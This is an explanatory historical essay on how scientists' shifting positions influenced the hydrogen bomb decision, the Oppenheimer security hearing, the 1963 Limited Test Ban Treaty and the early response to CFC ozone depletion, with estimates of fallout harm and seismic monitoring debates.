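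The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up the veto or let foreigners inspect its industry freely. In December, ten countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances.

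Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. It would have opened Soviet mines and factories to an international authority while the Americans still had the only bombs, and Stalin was already building his own. The United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) records that governments were still discussing atomic control in October 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

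### Changing positions on the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super", an atomic bomb heats deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so there was no obvious limit to the weapon's power. But deuterium was hard to ignite. It had to reach hundreds of millions of degrees, and by 1944 physicists at Los Alamos feared it would lose heat too quickly. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would ignite more easily, but making it used neutrons that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs.

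*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that most of the leading scientists in the hydrogen bomb debate changed sides, some of them several times. Histories of the bomb often describe two fixed camps instead, one led by Oppenheimer and the other by Edward Teller.

| Scientist | During the war | Late 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, uneasily | Against |
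| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviet Union built one |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid little attention | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Arthur Compton's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb was especially sharp. In September 1945 he wrote that the Scientific Panel would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. By 1947 or 1948 he thought the United States should be the first to have it.

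These scientists changed their views mainly because relations with the Soviet Union changed. They had learned very little in the meantime about how destructive a hydrogen bomb would be. They turned against the bomb when an international agreement seemed possible, and several returned to it when the Baruch Plan failed. They knew more than officials about whether the bomb would work, but not about what Stalin would do. Their reversals were also not public. They stated nearly all of these views in secret, so a voter in 1949 could not have known that the bomb's leading opponents had once recommended it.

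### The case for a crash programme

Between 1947 and 1949 hardly anyone worked on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it, for less than a year between them, and a few helpers. As late as 23 August 1949 he put the hydrogen bomb last on a list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos.

A few weeks later an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Los Alamos had based its planning on there being no such test until 1952. The Joint Committee, now chaired by McMahon, immediately raised the idea of an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, called for a programme on the scale of the one that had produced the atomic bomb. So the hydrogen bomb was on the agenda before most of the scientists who wanted it began to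 campaign.

Teller had argued for the hydrogen bomb since 1945. He said then that if such a bomb was possible, the United States could delay it by a few years but not prevent it, and that understanding its full dangers would put international control on a firmer footing. After the Soviet atomic test, he added that the Americans' situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviet Union demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first. He acted as a counter-expert to Oppenheimer, but their dispute took place in private.

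Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez took a similar warning to McMahon on 10 October. They said the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. They cited the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza's standing as a leading authority on light elements, and argued that a country unable to match the American stockpile of ordinary bombs had every reason to try for something bigger. A week later McMahon warned the AEC that there was "reason to fear" the Soviet Union had given the Super top priority. His later letter to Truman, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, repeated the points about Kapitza and the stockpile.

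The repetition is good evidence that Lawrence and Alvarez influenced how McMahon argued, though he was already inclined to agree with them. Their information was partly wrong, because Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and had since lost his institute. But they were right that Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov had joined the effort in 1948.

### The advice of October 1949

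James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the General Advisory Committee, wrote to Oppenheimer early in October that the country would build the weapon "over my dead body". Oppenheimer, who chaired the committee, was less certain. On 21 October he replied that it would be dangerous to treat the bomb as the way to save the country, but that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Eight days later, over lunch during the committee's meeting, he told Alvarez that the United States should not build it, because if it did not, the Soviet Union would not either.

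In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb. The eight members present did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they recommended studies of how to produce more fissionable material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a new reactor. They also admitted that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, which helped their opponents.

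Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the country should never build the weapon. They argued that it would be useful mainly for destroying vast areas and might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that having it would turn world opinion against the United States, and that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too. If the Soviet Union used one, they wrote, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stockpile of atomic bombs. They hoped that a refusal would set an example and place some limits on war.

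Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but proposed a weaker commitment. In their minority annex they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong, but they also wanted him to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. The full committee's report says some members thought the American commitment should depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a Soviet test, and that it could retaliate with atomic bombs if the Soviet Union used the weapon.

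McMahon attacked the military argument as inconsistent. If the Super could do no more than atomic bombs, he asked, why single it out, and if it was vastly more destructive, how could it lack military value? The committee's own figures help to explain the disagreement. The area that a bomb's blast destroys grows roughly as

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

so a bomb with 100 times the energy destroys about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. These are close to the 20 to 100 times that the majority gave. McMahon calculated that 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, and thought this showed how useful the new weapon would be. But by his own figures Moscow covered only about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110, and he knew of few other Soviet cities big enough to need one. He listed other possible targets, such as troops, oil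 fields and air bases. Even so, the advisers could consistently say that most of the extra destruction would fall on civilians and add little to American security.

McMahon had a better reply to the proposed pledge. American negotiators had insisted for three years that nobody could safely rely on unverified promises about atomic weapons, and Franck and Szilard had said much the same in 1945, yet two scientists were now proposing a "mere paper pledge". McMahon also doubted that distant instruments would identify a hydrogen explosion, and added that a test might reveal the Soviet programme too late for the United States to catch up. He was wrong about the instruments. In 1953 the Americans collected and identified debris from the first Soviet thermonuclear test. The problem of checking compliance returned in the negotiations for the 1963 test ban, in which the physicist Hans Bethe had a part.

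### Truman's decision

The AEC sent Truman the committee's report in November with a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which the commissioners split three to two against developing the bomb at that time. Lilienthal thought it would undermine American efforts for peace without adding to the country's strength. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, considered Baruch's plan outdated and hoped that restraint would help start new talks. He also noted that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly first and, if that failed, to develop the bomb with the military's agreement.

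By 25 November Strauss was urging Truman to proceed with the hydrogen bomb at the highest priority. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he wrote that it was unwise to give up any weapon an enemy could be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had told the Secretary of Defense two days earlier that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They thought this and other military considerations clearly outweighed any moral objections.

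Some of the debate became public in November, when a senator mentioned the "super bomb" on television, according to Air Force Magazine (2015). But scientists with clearances could not freely answer questions about the bomb, and the public heard little of the advisers' case. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a proper public statement, and Conant had raised the issue at the start of the discussion.

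On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950)). In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he ordered the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible and restricted the release of further official information about it (Truman, 1950).

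More openness might not have changed Truman's mind. Time reported that most of the people trying to influence him wanted the hydrogen bomb. One was Urey, who had fought the May-Johnson bill in 1945 and now said he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build it. The Soviet test explains the decision better than Teller's persistence does, because Teller had made much the same case for four years with little success. He, Lawrence and Alvarez contributed by assuring worried politicians that respected physicists thought the weapon was possible and urgent.

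Scientists still disagree about whether the committee was right. Herbert York, the physicist who first directed the weapons laboratory Teller had campaigned for, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice was basically sound. He thought the United States could have waited without serious danger because its atomic bombs were already so powerful. Sakharov, however, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since waiting might have been safe for the United States even if it did nothing to slow the Soviet programme.

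### Oppenheimer's second shift

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues showed that Teller's design would need far more tritium than expected and might not work even then. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb would compress a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignited. Atoms collide more often in densely packed fuel, so fusion can release energy faster than the fuel loses it.

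When Teller presented the idea at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951, Oppenheimer supported it. He later testified that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", while the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against pursuing it. In the first full test, in November 1952, the bomb exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. The Defense Department had already asked for a larger programme, and Foster cited recent developments as the reason in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

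Oppenheimer had changed his mind about what to do, although he did not think the hydrogen bomb had become any less dangerous. His new position fits badly with the majority annex, in which he had said that the country should never build one. His objection there was that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and that objection should not depend on whether the design is elegant. He could reasonably argue, however, that the chance to set an example had passed with Truman's order, and that if Americans could find a workable design, Soviet scientists could too.

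### The security hearing

By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the AEC. That December it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which he needed to see secret material and advise on weapons. Most of the charges concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives, which officials had known about for years. But they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and a claim that he had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

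The board that heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954 decided that he was loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". Teller had testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". In June the commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The commissioners based their ruling on Oppenheimer's associations and "fundamental defects" in his character rather than his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

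Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, considers the case a political attack whose result was decided in advance by the people behind it. Strauss broke the AEC's rules and probably the law, and Oppenheimer could not see the classified evidence against him because he no longer had a clearance. But Wellerstein also thinks that Oppenheimer would have struggled to pass a fair review. He had admitted lying to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his only explanation was that he had been "an idiot". Officials had tolerated these faults while they wanted his help, but the faults became grounds for removing him after his opposition to a weapon made enemies of the people who wanted it.

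Other advisers could conclude that anyone who opposed a favoured weapon might have to defend that advice years later, along with old friendships and mistakes. When Ed Friedman, then an undergraduate at MIT, tried to organise a protest for Oppenheimer, his professors told him to avoid drawing attention to himself. According to some accounts cited by Galison and Bernstein, Conant's opposition to the bomb may have kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences.

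It is hard to know how much advice the hearing suppressed, because people who keep quiet leave few records. Scientists continued to advise the government. Rabi, who called the hydrogen bomb evil and testified for Oppenheimer, succeeded him as chair of the General Advisory Committee, and President Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House in 1957. The hearing probably had a greater effect on younger scientists, who had less reputation to protect them, and on anyone with a past like Oppenheimer's.

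Oppenheimer withdrew from public life, as Wellerstein notes, although he could have used his fame to campaign outside the government. He died in 1967, and on 16 December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision against him. In her *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), she said that the AEC had violated its own regulations and that more evidence of bias had come to light over time. Senator Patrick Leahy welcomed the order as a reassurance to government scientists, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Leahy on DOE's decision to vacate flawed 1954 decision revoking Oppenheimer’s security*. But Granholm relied mainly on the AEC's procedural failures and did not rule that Oppenheimer had deserved his clearance.

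## The test ban: when a proposal could be checked

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 argued in secret about a weapon that nobody had built. Once governments began testing it, the argument affected people everywhere, because every open-air test spread fallout far beyond the test site. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Several physicists who had designed the weapons worked towards this treaty, but they probably had more influence on what it covered than on the leaders' decision to sign it.

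### Fallout

A nuclear explosion produces radioactive particles that rise with the cloud, drift on the wind and come down as fallout. In 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), almost twice what its designers expected. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout also reached the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and contributed to one man's death. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

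Fallout allowed many more people to join the debate. A scientist needed secret information about stockpiles and Soviet plans to judge whether the United States needed a bigger bomb, but any competent laboratory could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that the body stores in bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. The AEC denied that the nuclear tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium in food.

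Edward Teller replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. He was probably right about the risk to any one person. His critics were adding up very small risks across billions of people, most of whom lived in countries that had no bomb and had never agreed to the tests.

### Sakharov's estimate

Andrei Sakharov supplied the main idea for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953. In 1955, the shock wave from a test of a more powerful design killed a soldier and a small girl. That evening Sakharov proposed a toast to bombs that exploded over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with an obscene story. Sakharov took it to mean that scientists should build the weapons and leave their use to others, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*.

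In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked Sakharov to write an article against the "clean" hydrogen bomb that Teller was promoting, which would produce little ordinary fallout. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov treated the article as more than propaganda. Even a clean bomb releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Plants absorb the carbon and people eat the plants. Half of the carbon-14 remains after 5,700 years.

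Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the harm by multiplying three numbers:

victims per megaton = dose per person × number of people × cases per unit of dose

Sakharov estimated that one megaton would give each person a dose of 0.00075 roentgens (an older unit of radiation), spread over thousands of years. He assumed a future world population of 30 billion and three cases of serious illness for every 10,000 people exposed to one roentgen each. With his rounding, this came to 6,600 victims per megaton over about 8,000 years. Strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000. Later writers often call all of them deaths, but Sakharov also counted people with hereditary diseases.

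Sakharov's calculation depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to radiation however small the dose, so that giving a thousandth of a roentgen to each of a billion people causes as many illnesses as giving one roentgen to each of a million. If the body can fully repair the damage from very small doses, nearly all of the victims he counted would be unharmed, because he did not expect testing at the current rate to give anyone more than about one roentgen.

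von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, checked the estimate against modern figures. Sakharov's future population was probably about three times too large, but he set the risk of cancer too low, and the two errors roughly cancel. Scaled up to all the atmospheric tests ever held, his carbon-14 figure gives about 3 million victims, while von Hippel's range is 1.3 to 5.2 million. Von Hippel also assumed that there is no safe dose, so the agreement does not test that assumption. Nor could anyone confirm it by counting the victims, because far more people get the same diseases from other causes.

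The article had little effect as a public reversal, and hardly anybody in the West noticed it. It appeared in June 1958, three months after the Soviet Union had announced that it would stop testing, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, personally approved a popular version for foreign readers. Sakharov was therefore supporting his government's policy and risked little. His weapons work was also secret, so foreigners could not know that he was a designer of the hydrogen bombs he was warning them about.

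### Sakharov against Khrushchev

Sakharov's position became riskier when the United States and Britain kept testing and Khrushchev decided to do the same. In September 1958 he took Kurchatov five proposals, which he recalled in memoirs excerpted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). He proposed that the Soviet Union hold no tests for at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement, that designers alter the bombs awaiting tests so the military could deploy them untested, and that officials drop the rule that every design needed a test. He also wanted the government to fund better computers and experiments that simulated parts of an explosion.

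Kurchatov flew to the Crimea to present this concrete proposal to Khrushchev, who rejected it. Sakharov heard that Khrushchev never trusted Kurchatov again. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, before all three powers paused in November.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that he would end the pause in testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and would damage the disarmament talks. At dinner Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour or more, saying scientists should leave politics to politicians and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

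Sakharov obeyed and led the design of the largest bomb ever tested, which exploded in October 1961 with a force of at least 50 megatons. He had halved its planned power to reduce the harm, but by his own carbon-14 figure it would still sicken or kill more than 300,000 people. He may have thought he would lose all influence if he refused.

In September 1962 Sakharov's influence was not enough to prevent a single duplicate test. Two Soviet laboratories had designed nearly identical bombs, and Sakharov offered to withdraw his own laboratory's version so that only one test would be needed. The minister in charge ignored the offer. When Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to object, the minister secretly moved the second test several hours earlier. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He later wrote that he had learned "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

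### Bethe, Pauling and the Pugwash meetings

American scientists had more ways to influence their government. Hans Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and then worked on it, so officials could hardly say he didn't understand weapons. Early in 1958, as one of President Eisenhower's new science advisers, he led a study of whether a test ban was technically feasible.

Bethe's panel expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. It also concluded that monitoring stations, inspections and flights over Soviet territory could police a ban, though small underground tests would be hard to detect. Its members could not agree whether stopping tests would bring a net military advantage, according to the conclusions published by the Office of the Historian. Teller exaggerated when he complained that the panel had ignored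 deliberate cheating, since Bethe and the physicist Harold Brown had written an appendix on concealment.

Eisenhower then proposed that experts from both sides meet in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They finished on 21 August 1958, and the next day he offered to stop testing for a year. The timing is good evidence that the scientists' work mattered to him. But his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had been urging a step like this for months to improve the country's image, so the experts' report may have made it easier for Eisenhower to do what he already wanted.

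Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, tried mainly to influence public opinion. He gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*. In 1958 he also published his own estimate that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. Pauling already opposed nuclear weapons, so his petition was not a change of mind, but the signatures made it difficult for the AEC to dismiss the fear of fallout as ignorance.

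Joseph Rotblat, who had been unable to explain in public why he left the bomb project in 1944, spent much of his later life arranging for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to talk. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957, and became their first secretary-general. The Soviet government would not let Sakharov attend. At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested that sealed automatic instruments, nicknamed "black boxes", could record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff. Within months Soviet diplomats adopted the idea, and the two governments were discussing where to put the instruments, but the final treaty did not include them.

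### What seismic stations could detect

A test in the open air is hard to hide because it sends out pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts at Geneva agreed that posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could sample the fallout to detect a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) at altitudes of up to 10 kilometres. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 times as powerful.

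A deep underground test may release no debris, leaving only the shaking of the ground as evidence, and earthquakes cause shaking too. To distinguish the two, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the rock slips, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. When the signal is weak, background vibration can hide that first movement, and nobody can then tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

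The number of stations therefore depended on how small a test governments insisted on catching. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount the bargaining in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Soviet experts suggested 100 to 110 posts, while two young Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, expecting it to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit. These estimates were all based on measurements from a single underground test.

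More underground tests in Nevada that October seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic. Soviet and American scientists met again late in 1959 and disagreed about how to read the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the formulas that each side used to relate an explosion's energy Y, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude M:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

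Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ by half a magnitude at one kiloton. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, that difference greatly changes how many earthquakes monitors would have to distinguish from a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year and the Soviet scientists 3,000. Every expert at the meeting took his own country's side, and each group's answer suited its government. Barth found no sign, however, that the Americans had orders to disagree or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments.

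Some of the American pessimism was wrong. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton test. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was close to zero. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and Burr and Montford note that secrecy delayed the correction for several years.

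### Teller's big hole

Teller doubted that any network would be good enough. He compared a test ban to Prohibition, in which "the bootlegger has a great advantage" over the police. At his suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, worked out how a cheat might muffle an explosion. If a bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking. The distant signal might then be 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton test would look like a one-kiloton test.

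Bethe wanted a ban, but he checked the theory and helped to present it to the Soviet delegation in 1959. Because the theory weakened the case for a ban, his involvement made it much harder to dismiss as one of Teller's debating points. The presentation also damaged the talks. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", since the theory implied that Americans expected them to cheat on an enormous scale.

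The theory was sound, but cheating would have been much harder than it implied. A White House panel thought a cavity would probably weaken the signal only about tenfold, and small experiments also suggested a factor below 300. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just a tenth of a kiloton, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

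Diplomats meanwhile negotiated over inspections. The Americans first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory, came down to eight or ten, and might have accepted five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He accused the West of trying to send in spies, and admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Better instruments might have reduced the number of inspections needed, but they could not have overcome his objection to letting inspectors in.

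### Leaving underground tests out

A treaty that allowed underground tests would not require inspections of Soviet territory, because each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's borders. Explosions in the air also spread most of the fallout. Sakharov later wrote that exempting underground tests solved both the contamination and monitoring problems.

Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, before Sakharov took up the idea, and the Western powers offered a fuller version in August 1962. The Soviet government refused both times. Its own similar proposal of 1961 would have suspended underground tests as well. In the spring of 1963, according to sakharov.space, Viktor Adamskii, a physicist who worked under Sakharov, drafted a memorandum urging Khrushchev to accept the narrower ban. Sakharov used his contacts to get it to the leadership quickly.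 Adamskii later said that worries about fallout had led him and his colleagues to make the attempt.

On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that set no conditions on underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text within ten days of starting work, and ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty had five short articles and did not provide for inspectors.

Teller urged the Senate to reject the treaty, warning that it would give away the country's future safety. Bethe supported it as a useful first step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it only after President Kennedy promised a large programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on 24 September.

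### Why Khrushchev and Kennedy agreed

The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with persuading the Soviet leaders to accept the limited ban. The timing fits, since Khrushchev had rejected the idea outright until late that spring. But von Hippel bases his claim that the leadership listened on Sakharov's own memoirs, and a Kremlin document citing the memorandum would be much stronger evidence. Khrushchev had also rejected Sakharov's advice in 1958, 1961 and 1962, so something besides the quality of the advice had probably changed.

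The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders keener to reach some agreement. It does not explain why they settled on a partial ban, because for months afterwards they kept arguing about inspections under a complete one. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and within weeks he offered to accept a partial ban.

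Both leaders had other reasons to sign. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China. Khrushchev was worried about West Germany, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling bitterly. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the Moscow talks by mentioning the burden of military spending. The two countries had also just completed enormous series of atmospheric tests, and American strategists were losing interest in very large warheads, so giving up these tests was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1958.

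Public protest had been pushing governments in the same direction for much longer. It helped bring about the 1958 pause but could not prevent Khrushchev from ending it. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, warned him about world opinion in September 1961, Khrushchev defended the new tests as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Protest had more effect on the Senate in 1963, when years of campaigning had made the treaty popular.

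The crisis and the leaders' own interests probably explain why there was a treaty in 1963, but the scientists' work explains much more about what it covered. Research on fallout gave governments more reason to single out atmospheric tests, and the dispute over earthquakes and cavities gave them more reason to exempt underground ones. Teller's arguments therefore affected the treaty almost as much as Sakharov's, although Teller opposed it.

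### Testing after 1963

By the end of 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded about 409 megatons in the atmosphere, 264 of them in American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962. The three countries exploded none there after the treaty. France and China refused to sign, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980, but together they added only 31 megatons, about 7% of the final total.

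Sakharov estimated that each megaton tested would eventually harm 10,000 people. By that figure, each further year of testing at the signatories' 1961 and 1962 pace would have harmed about 1.3 million people, while a year at the 10 to 15 megatons he had assumed in 1958 would have harmed 100,000 to 150,000. At either rate, his later claim that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly millions, is reasonable if there is no safe dose of radiation.

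The treaty did far less to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week, and the superpowers kept developing new weapons. Difficulties with verification cannot explain all of this, because Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the American government had wanted in 1963. But the weapons laboratories had come to depend on those tests, and governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996.

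## Ozone: how measurements and the manufacturers' reversal led to a phase-out

Unlike Sakharov and Bethe, who warned about weapons they had helped to design, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had not helped to develop the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) they were the first to warn about. Those who later changed their minds were people who had doubted the warning and the companies that made CFCs. DuPont, the largest of these companies, accepted international limits in 1986 and in 1988 decided to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990. DuPont's decisions helped, but by 1988 the company and the governments were largely reacting to the same new measurements.

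### How one chlorine atom destroys so much ozone

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Two of the most widely used were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). Manufacturers valued them because they are non-toxic and react with almost nothing, but their low reactivity also lets them reach the ozone layer. Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) describes three ways the lower atmosphere removes most gases. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out those that dissolve, and oxidation destroys nearly all those with hydrogen attached to carbon. CFCs are colourless, hardly dissolve and contain no hydrogen, so they survive all three.

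Air currents eventually carry some of them 25 to 30 kilometres up, above most of the ozone. The ultraviolet light there is energetic enough to break off a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide passes its oxygen to a loose oxygen atom that could otherwise have formed new ozone. The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle. On average, it destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. By the 1970s, people were releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

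The damage would also last a long time. If factories release the same amount R every year and the average molecule survives for T years, the quantity in the air eventually settles at

quantity = R × T

In the early 1970s the air held about as much CFC as manufacturers were then producing every five years. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average, so the amount in the air could grow roughly tenfold even if production never increased. Even if production stopped, 37% of the CFC-11 would still be in the air 50 years later.

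### The warning and what it cost Rowland

Rowland had spent his career studying radioactive chemicals, and neither he nor Molina knew much about the atmosphere when they began. They published their finding that CFCs threatened the ozone layer in *Nature* in June 1974. Rowland and Molina (2001) recall in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* that hardly anyone reacted. Looking back, Molina was not surprised, since they were describing an invisible gas that threatened an invisible layer that blocked invisible rays. In September they told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that people should stop releasing CFCs. Reporters became interested once they realised that the sources of CFCs included the 30 or 40 spray cans in a typical American home.

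DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years while the industry paid for more research. A spokesman said that businesses relying on CFCs added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Three senators recalled this pledge in 1988.

Rowland faced a severe backlash for campaigning. Brooks (2012) writes in *Sherwood Rowland* that colleagues shunned him, that almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and that no industry group did for 12 years. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* blacklisting, newspaper advertisements attacking the science, and a trade magazine's suggestion that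 Rowland and Molina were working for the KGB. Andersen and colleagues took part in the later phase-out and are hardly neutral about the industry, but their account is consistent with Brooks's.

### Lovelock's change of mind

James Lovelock could have been the first to discover the danger of CFCs. In 1971 he compared estimates with Ray McCarthy, who ran DuPont's CFC laboratory. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, Lovelock's estimate of the CFCs in the air was about the same as McCarthy's estimate of all that had ever escaped. Evidently almost nothing was destroying them. Lovelock concluded that CFCs would be useful for tracing the movement of air, and said in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

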